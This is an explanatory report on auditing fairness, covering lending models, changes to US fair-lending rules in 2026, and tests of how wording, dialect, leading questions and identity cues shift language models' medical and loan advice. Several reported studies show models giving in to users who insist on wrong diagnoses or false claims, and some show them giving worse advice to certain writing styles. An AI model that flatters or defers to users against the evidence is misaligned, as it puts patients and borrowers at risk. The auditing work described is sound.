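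A model that isn't given group membership will make such errors whenever groups with the same recorded features have different risks. For instance, the platform's data may not show whether a borrower has relatives who could help them through a bad month, so two borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories may have different risks. Coots and colleagues offer this as one of many possible causes and don't treat the miscalibration as proof that the developers were careless.

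### What adding race and sex would change

The researchers then trained a model that did use race and sex. Its scores were calibrated for every group, but its AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the model without them. A developer who checked only overall performance would hardly have noticed a difference. For applicants, the new model would have changed the following:

| | Approval rate | Average APR |
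|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 3 points lower | 0.8 points higher |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | about 1 point higher | roughly unchanged |
| Women | 1.5 points higher | roughly unchanged |
| Men | 0.5 points lower | 0.3 points higher |

US lenders can't use such a model, because basing a credit decision on race or sex is disparate treatment even if it corrects an error. Congress passed the main lending laws about 50 years ago, when loan officers met applicants in person and could favour whomever they liked. Hiding race and sex was an obvious remedy. Coots and colleagues argue that with algorithms, hiding them can lead to equally creditworthy people paying different prices.

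There is still a strong argument for the ban. With the corrected model, two people with identical finances would pay different rates because of their race, and a Black borrower who was going to repay would pay more because other Black borrowers had defaulted. A model without race also charges some people more because others defaulted, but it doesn't group them by race. The best solution would be to find new features that explain the difference in risk, though nobody knows what they are or how hard they would be to collect.

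Black borrowers got cheap credit from the platform for their level of risk, but the loans did not simply benefit them. Of these borrowers, 13.4% defaulted, which damages a person's credit record for years.

### What a profit test misses

A profit test can't detect unfair refusals. Suppose 100 equally reliable people from each group apply, and the lender approves all of Group A but only a random half of Group B. If it charges everyone the same rate, its returns on the two groups will match. But the adverse impact ratio, which is Group B's approval rate divided by Group A's, would be 0.5, so an auditor should also calculate that ratio and investigate any gap in approvals.

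The test also relies on average returns, so it can miss a lender that overcharges older women and undercharges younger ones but earns a normal return on women overall. It assumes that prices should depend only on risk, which a lender might dispute if one group has fewer competing offers and is willing to pay more. US courts have rejected that defence. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), the court refused to accept "market forces" as a justification for differences in loan terms between African American and White borrowers. The test is therefore meant to detect profit gaps that arise because a lender exploits a group's lack of alternatives.

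The audit covered one platform's loans from one year. Borrowers were repaying them during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected groups differently in ways that no 2019 model could have predicted. Errors in estimated race may also have distorted the gaps. Still, the direction of the errors is probably not unique to this platform. Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and, in lending to people with poor credit, overestimated women's risk.

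### How lenders test their own models

Lenders rarely publish their tests, so Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams usually start by rating each model's risk, and they give the most thorough tests to models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve or price loans.

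Reviewers first check whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is closely correlated with a protected attribute. Lenders often keep colour-coded lists in which green features are safe to use, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned.

For the riskiest models, the team then looks for disparate impact. Common measures are the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 100, the standardised mean difference is 0.3. No interviewee described a standard method that all lenders follow. One lender compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and is satisfied if the model doesn't widen the difference between groups.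 This check could catch a model that overestimates women's risk, but a model can pass it with any gap in approvals that matches past defaults.

Some lenders test much less. A lawyer at one lender said it often doesn't test models built from ordinary credit data, partly because it wouldn't know what to change. An engineer said firms mostly test for bias by race and sex because regulators seemed content with that, although the law covers other attributes.

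If a model fails, most lenders look for an alternative by removing one feature at a time. Several interviewees considered this method useless for complex models. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

Business executives, not the fair-lending team, decide whether to adopt the alternative. They can legally keep a model with a disparity if it meets a legitimate business need, and one lawyer thought they had no duty to make unprofitable decisions. Executives vary widely in how much accuracy they will give up. Some accept no loss, and one interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUROC was meaningful.

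Many lenders also keep data on race and sex from the people who build their models, because they fear that using it in development would count as disparate treatment. At some firms the builders can't see the test results either, so they have to fix a model without knowing what is wrong with it, and they and the testers send versions back and forth. One lender lets its builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits how often, since someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information. Black and colleagues think lenders are too cautious about what the law allows, and found that this caution keeps them from using more effective methods.

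The prospect of an examination motivated lenders most. Unlike most civil rights agencies, bank regulators can inspect a company without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer, who worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". That prospect also encouraged some lenders to focus on paperwork that would satisfy an examiner instead of looking hard for a better model.

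The study didn't include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' work too favourably. It also describes practices from before the federal government changed its rules. If examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders may now test less even if borrowers can still sue.

### The change in federal law

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 it included an "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a policy with an unjustified disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and declared that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. Its final rule took effect on 21 July (CFPB, 2026).

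The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau concluded that this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of an action. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports that the bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) supports the rule on practical grounds, as a return to clarity after years of well-intentioned theories that went beyond the text.

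Critics reply that the bureau has overturned a settled reading. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says Congress, courts and regulators had agreed on that reading for 50 years, including the CFPB under three previous administrations. It links the change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

Both sides trace the effects test to the Act's legislative history. The old regulation cited that history as evidence that Congress wanted such a test. In a passage quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, the bureau objects that earlier interpretations relied "solely" on the history and ignored the Act's wording. The legal question is therefore how much weight to give Congress's stated intent when the text of the Act doesn't mention effects.

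On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the removal of the effects test and the part of the rule that narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. They are also challenging the part that stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which are meant to help underserved borrowers. In Rouzer's announcement, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs, says that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", in an age of AI-enhanced financial products. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second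 against the rule.

The rule changes what the CFPB will enforce, but it doesn't settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's view. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, so the rule matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. Disparate treatment remains illegal, so lenders still have to check their features for close proxies.

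Other federal agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Later that month, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged special purpose credit programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The CFPB also removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. The agency said this would cut costs that could otherwise reduce lending, but it also means outside auditors can't use those data to compare prices.

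### What bank examiners look at

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, published a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), covers credit decisions as well as payments, fraud detection and customer service, and its 16 components include compliance, testing and accountability. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI of every kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

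The OCC's supervisory framework doesn't require banks to do anything. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC describes it as a resource for examiners, who should look more closely at uses of AI with more serious consequences but shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC reasons that banks have long experience with new technology and already have controls on their models, and the framework is meant to supplement those controls.

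Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's guidance leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complains that the guidance ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, lets banks judge for themselves how AI affects fair lending, and doesn't hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible. The group wants lenders to explain every unfavourable credit decision they make with AI and to have their models independently audited.

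The OCC's argument would be stronger if the earlier guidance on lending models were still in place. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The OCC expects the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a language model that assesses loan files. Regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out many of the answers themselves in the meantime.

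### State action

Some states are applying their own anti-discrimination laws to AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts. The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). For one product, Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones and led to a disparate impact in approvals and loan terms.

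Adjusting a regression for a feature like a college's default rate would make a gap vanish from the results. The rate may well help predict repayment, but it also counts earlier students' defaults against a reliable one. Earnest agreed to stop using the rate and a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The company must also adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

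In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed regulation on disparate impact that covers home lending among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, saying that the state ignored limits the Supreme Court set in a 2015 housing case (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association claims that, under the rule, a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

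The objection to census figures has some merit. If a group makes up 20% of a state's population but 10% of a lender's applicants and 10% of its approvals, the lender has approved the group at the same rate as everyone else, but a comparison with the census suggests it approved half as many as it should have. Applicant data can also mislead, because a lender that discourages people from applying will look fair if the auditor counts only those who applied. The association also argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. But a lender can also comply by measuring its gaps by race and then choosing among models that don't use race. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it.

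State examiners may influence everyday testing more than these lawsuits do. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though many of the largest have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published a list of questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request, along with a way to sort AI uses by risk, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank that expects those questions has a reason to keep records of its approval rates, returns and search for alternatives, even if no federal examiner asks for them.

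## Testing how user input changes a language model's answers

A lending model receives the same fields for every applicant, but two people with the same illness or debts can describe them very differently to a chatbot. An auditor therefore needs to check whether the wording changes the chatbot's advice when the facts stay the same.

### Why wording matters

A language model's reply depends on the whole prompt, including its tone, spelling, dialect, the order of its contents and any guess the user makes. Style can affect the reply because the model learned from text in which terse clinical notes and panicky forum posts tend to be followed by different kinds of answer. Later training can also make the model more likely to agree with the user. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scoring models developers use in training reward such agreement.

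Wording can do harm in four main ways:

- Users leave out facts. For example, someone asks about a headache without mentioning that they take a blood thinner.
- Users ask leading questions, and the model agrees with a false assumption.
- A style of writing is more common in one social group, and the model gives worse answers to messages in that style.
- Clinical notes contain judgemental wording, such as "claims to be in pain", and the model recommends less treatment.

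Suppose a model is 10 percentage points less accurate when a message is colloquial. If half of one group's messages and a tenth of another's are colloquial, the first group loses 5 points of accuracy on average and the second loses 1. The auditor therefore needs to know how often each group writes colloquially as well as how much colloquial wording lowers the model's accuracy.

### The test procedure

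1. Collect real requests. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, offer a starting point for health: 11,000 real conversations with chatbots, including many with missing context or leading questions.
2. Write variants that keep the facts, changing one thing at a time, such as the spelling or the tone.
3. Ask experts whether the right answer is still the same. They should look for added facts as well as missing ones, and no expert should answer two versions of the same case.
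4. Run every version several times, including the original, because answers also vary by chance.
5. Compare the answers with each other and with the experts' answers, separately for each group and each kind of error.

Suppose a model answers 340 of 400 original requests correctly and 320 of the rewritten ones. This 5-point drop could come from 60 changed answers, 40 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If rewriting did not affect accuracy, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

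Tests that leave out a fact need different scoring, because the right answer may change. If the message doesn't mention that the person takes a blood thinner, the model can't take it into account, but a good reply includes a question about what medicines the person takes.

### Typos and tone in patient messages

*The Medium is the Message*, a June 2025 study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, tested four models, including GPT-4, on nine altered versions of 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, while others changed only the style or formatting. The models advised whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

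The table shows results for the advice on managing at home. The figures are percentage points above chance variation, which the researchers measured by rerunning the original messages.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

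The row for extra spaces is the clearest evidence of a fault, since a space carries no medical information. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so an auditor checking only accuracy would have missed the rise in patients wrongly told to stay at home.

The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, some presented as conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every alteration. Changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender had oddly similar effects, so something common to all the altered versions may have caused part of the drop.

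### Comparing models with clinicians

A change in a model's advice is more worrying if clinicians would have given the same advice for both versions of the input. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers from four models and 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts, with three students reading each text. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models' answers more than the students'.

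The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers assessed stability with mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that never recommends home care gives the same answer every time, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in this study recommended home care for almost nobody and tests or referrals for almost everybody, so they would have scored low even if their answers had been stable.

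When the students read cases that GPT-4 had turned into conversations and then summarised, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. A hospital that uses AI summaries should therefore test how its clinicians respond to them, because a test that uses only models could miss the problem.

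A stronger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), found that GPT-4o lost accuracy on emotional or colloquial messages. Gourabathina and colleagues compared five models with ten physicians, who averaged 12 years' experience, on deciding whether patients needed home care, a visit or a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The scoring method raised the physicians' figure, because the correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians, including the one being scored.

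Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts by accident. To check, the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after rewriting. The models still became less accurate on average across the four kinds of rewrite:

| Model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
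| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The most stable model, MedGemma-27B, was also the least accurate on the original cases, so a hospital can't choose a model on stability alone.

In this comparison, rewriting often made models recommend more unnecessary care, whereas *The Medium is the Message* found that more patients lost a recommendation for care. The studies used different models, but both results could hold for the same model. If rewriting 100 messages adds an unnecessary visit for nine patients and removes a necessary one for four, the clinic gets busier but four patients are put at risk, so the auditor should count the two errors separately.

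### Patients' own voices and dialect

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one focused on money and work, and one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve fairly small open models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third.

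In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia had no hallucinations. In the third voice, the patient said they did not see "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but when given the version in the third voice, eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts. But the retellings in the patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, about half no longer gave the age as a number, and most contained new relevant details, such as a home remedy. On the 106 questions where both retellings stated the age and added at most one such detail, the gap was 6.5 points, compared with 9.6 overall. These differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

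Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the gap. Having them rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note and then answer from the note alone halved the gap and raised accuracy for the patients' voices by 3.9 points. However, the models sometimes added plausible but invented details to the notes, so a hospital that adopts this method has to audit the notes too.

Dialect can signal race or class without anyone stating them. Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, found in 2024 that language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, and that the dialect alone could make the models' decisions covertly prejudiced. The newer medical tests don't show whether current models still do this, because their rewrites changed tone, formatting or storytelling style, not dialect. To find out, an auditor could ask speakers of a dialect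 to write the same facts in that dialect and in standard English. Having a language model imitate the dialect is cheaper but may produce a caricature.

### Judgemental words in clinical notes

When a hospital uses a language model to read records, staff write the text it reads, and patients may never see it. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) describes research from 2023 suggesting that misleading context in a patient's history could bias ChatGPT's diagnoses. The paper gives the example of a note calling a patient "anxious about her symptoms", which might push the model towards a psychological explanation. This evidence is second-hand and concerns an old model, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is today.

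The auditor takes real notes, replaces "insists that the pain is severe" with "reports severe pain", and checks whether the model recommends different pain relief or tests. Even a small effect matters if a word search, like the one for training data, shows that staff use such wording mostly about one group.

### Leading questions and false beliefs

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". The models received the same summaries of clinical trials each time, so their conclusions should have matched. The conclusions matched for 72.0% of these pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The framing therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points of the disagreement, and the rest is chance variation.

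The effect grew to nearly 8 points in conversations where the user kept arguing for the same view. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference, perhaps because the models were given the evidence.

Models are less reliable when the user states a false belief. Yun and colleagues cite research in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time. In October 2026, Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. After the model gave its first diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted on a different one for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the suggested disease was a close alternative to the right one.

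| Model | Changed its diagnosis when the patient suggested a close alternative | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The first column includes changes to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. When patients only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, the models changed their diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average.

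Not every changed diagnosis was a mistake, since most of the cases came from a difficult collection on which the models' first diagnosis was often wrong. The harm is clearer on the easier exam questions, where Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points of accuracy when the patient suggested a close alternative. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may differ for people who use it.

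The patient's story also affected how often models adopted a wrong diagnosis. The rate was highest, at 43% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of doctors dismissing their concerns. If doctors do dismiss one group more often, its members have more reason to write such messages, and a chatbot may then confirm their mistaken guesses.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it was part of the first question, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. An earlier test on the same collection of questions found the opposite pattern, so the effect of timing isn't settled. Both rates in *Why LLMs Give In* are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, probably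 because the user objected only once and the questions were mostly factual.

Users who said they were physicians got the models to abandon a correct answer 9.0% of the time, compared with about 5% for laypeople. Invented sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim when it appeared in the first question, but less likely when it came as a later challenge. Giving the models the verified answer helped, although they still abandoned it in 6.3% of later challenges. Results varied more between questions than between models, so an auditor with a limited budget should add new questions before repeating existing ones more times.

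### What happens with real users

Tests with tidy prompts overstate how well a chatbot works in practice. In these tests, the prompt contains every relevant fact and no mistaken guess, and the researcher reads the whole reply. Even the tests with altered wording are tidier than real conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients used clinical terms that few laypeople would use.

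Bean and colleagues measured the difference in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), they then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they liked. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives these results:

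| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 95% | less than 35% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | about 44% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

Yun and colleagues attribute the decline to vague or incomplete questions, but Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some participants also misunderstood or ignored the advice. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the decline partly to inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a higher exam score wouldn't prove that they do better with users, since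 the 2024 models already did well without them.

An auditor can separate the causes of failure by reading the conversations. Suppose that, in 100 conversations, 80 users mention the key facts, the chatbot names the right condition for 60 of them, and 35 of those 60 choose it. Then 20 conversations failed because the user left out key facts, 20 because the chatbot didn't name the right condition, and 25 because the user didn't recognise the right answer. Comparing these failures between, for example, native and non-native English speakers would show where a gap between the groups arises.

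One remedy for missing facts is a chatbot that asks for them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Webster, Virmani and colleagues (2025) built one and compared it with an ordinary chatbot in a blinded, randomised study. Participants rated the chatbot that asked for missing facts as more helpful and more relevant to their concerns. Those ratings don't measure whether people made better decisions. Testing that would require a trial like Bean's.

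### Loan and money advice

All the experiments above concern medicine, and a lender can't assume that its own chatbot has similar error rates, so it has to run the test itself. Testing is easier for a lender in one respect, because it can check the answers to many financial questions with arithmetic instead of a panel of experts.

Suppose a customer owes $3,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and is offered a loan at 30% over the same period. The correct answer to both "Would this loan save me money?" and "This loan will save me money, right?" is no. The auditor can ask the chatbot both questions, then repeat them with spelling mistakes, in a dialect, or without the card's interest rate. If the rate is missing, the chatbot should ask for it.

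The auditor should also check whether the chatbot encourages people to apply and which products it mentions. The lender's approval rates won't show whether the chatbot steers people who write in a certain way towards expensive loans or discourages them from applying.

### When the answer should change

Sometimes a model should answer differently because the new wording carries different information. "I'm short of breath" and "I can't finish a sentence" describe different levels of danger. MedPerturb used a model to make messages more colourful, with words such as "really" and "very", and more uncertain, with words such as "maybe". "Very bad chest pain" may be more urgent than "chest pain", and "maybe some chest pain" less urgent, so some of the changes in the models' answers could be reasonable.

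Checking with physicians helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because two versions can get the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues point out in *Sense and Sensitivity*. A physician might want to see both patients, but one today and the other next week. The auditor should also ask experts about urgency, and give more weight to changes that can't carry medical meaning, such as extra spaces.

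A chatbot can also reasonably adapt its explanation to the reader. Someone who writes in simple language may want a simple reply, and a physician may want a technical one, but the decision about whether the patient needs care should stay the same.

Because users are sometimes right, the auditor should include cases in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it. A model that ignored every user's guess would score perfectly on a test made up only of false guesses, but it would also ignore a patient who correctly pointed out its mistake. The auditor should report both how often the model keeps its correct answers when users disagree and how often it keeps its wrong ones. A model that keeps 95% of its correct answers but also 90% of its wrong ones is mostly ignoring the user.

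## Testing a language model by changing only the person's identity

A counterfactual test changes only the person's identity and keeps the rest of the case the same, unlike the tests in the last section, which changed the wording of a message but not the person.

### The procedure

1. Collect or write the cases. Each one should leave the model a real decision to make.
2. Remove cases in which identity should affect the answer. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, for example, and a man doesn't. US lenders can't base a decision on race or sex, so a test of loan advice has nothing of this kind to remove.
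3. Choose the cue that will signal identity, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label.
4. Make the versions of each case identical apart from the cue.
5. If the cue is a name, use several names for each group.
6. Pair the runs, so that each answer is compared with the answer to the same case under another identity. If the model accepts a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, use the same seed for both.
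7. Before seeing any answers, write down which groups and outcomes to compare and how to correct for the number of comparisons.

Suppose an auditor runs 200 emergency cases twice, once with a White patient and once with a Black patient, and the model's urgency rating differs in 30 of them, a flip rate of 15%. If the Black patient is rated more urgent in 16 cases and less urgent in 14, the two groups fare about the same overall. If the split is 2 and 28, the model gives the Black patient lower priority in a net 13% of cases. The auditor should report the direction of the changes as well as the flip rate, and compare the flip rate with the instability floor, since some ratings would change on a rerun even if the patient's identity stayed the same.

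A test case can hide bias if it already contains the answer. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked four models to assess patients' pain from cases that included each patient's own pain rating. The models repeated that rating in 61% to 100% of answers, and in those answers there was no judgement for bias to affect. The researchers then replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

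A model can also pass this kind of test by ignoring everything the auditor adds. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, checked for this by adding facts that ought to matter. When they added an active seizure, a model they had trained on triage cases raised the urgency every time, so its weak response to race and housing was not just a result of ignoring added text.

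### Keeping the rest of the case the same

Even a one-sentence edit can change more than identity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a description such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" to the start of medical exam questions, and 20.3% of answers changed across six models. But one of the questions was about a 25-year-old woman, so the edited version described a patient with two ages and two sexes. Some answers may have changed because of such contradictions. Others would have changed on a rerun without the edit, and the researchers didn't subtract these from the total.

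Real records are harder to edit because signs of identity are scattered through them. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the triage decisions recorded at a hospital in Bordeaux. They used a second model to swap the patient's sex in both the written notes and the sex field of each record. The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent rating. In a US data set, the gap was 2.2 points.

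Editing only the notes gave a very different result. The edited version tended to get a more urgent rating, by a net 10.3 points when the edit changed a man to a woman and by 12.3 points when it changed a woman to a man. Because the rating moved the same way in both cases, the likely cause was the editing itself, or the mismatch between the notes and the sex field. An auditor who had only changed men to women would have concluded that the model strongly favoured women. Swapping in both directions exposes this kind of error. The small gap that remained is evidence about the decisions the model learned to imitate, and may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

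One name per group isn't enough, because a model can respond to a particular name rather than to the group. Young and Matthews used two per group. One of the models they tested, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from a single White male name. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. With Greg Baker alone, the audit would have reported a small bias against White men. The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two names, but they couldn't have noticed it with only one name per group.

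### How the choice of cue changes the result

Auditors usually pick one demographic cue and assume that another would have given the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). The simulated users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on race or sex.

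They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with four cues for race. They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2 identified a Black user as Black.

| Cue | What the model received | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory note with a first name, such as Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6% |
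| Dialect | The question rewritten in African American English | 9.7% |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation with a real user from the group | under 2% |

For each of the nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues compared the average outcome for Black and White users under each cue. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave opposite results about which group did better, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. An auditor using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations and chat history in five, while names rarely did.

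Names and labels may agree partly because both reach the model as a short memory note, so the majority result isn't necessarily right. Many of the gaps were also small. With names and chat histories, outcomes for Black and White users were nearly equal on average, so the direction of the gap could reverse without much change in anyone's advice.

The type of cue affected the answers more than the group did. For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. These shifts were very similar for Black and White users under the same cue, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 for the same group under different cues.

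One reason is that models rarely read some cues as signs of race, as the table shows. Another is that cues carry other information. A chat history adds length and topics, and a dialect changes the grammar of the question itself. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in any other model's. These gaps affect people who write in the dialect whether or not the model associates it with race, but removing racial associations wouldn't close them. A developer would have to fix how the model handles grammar. The dialect test also compared African American English only with standard English, and not with a comparable White dialect, so its results don't show whether models react to this dialect or to non-standard English in general.

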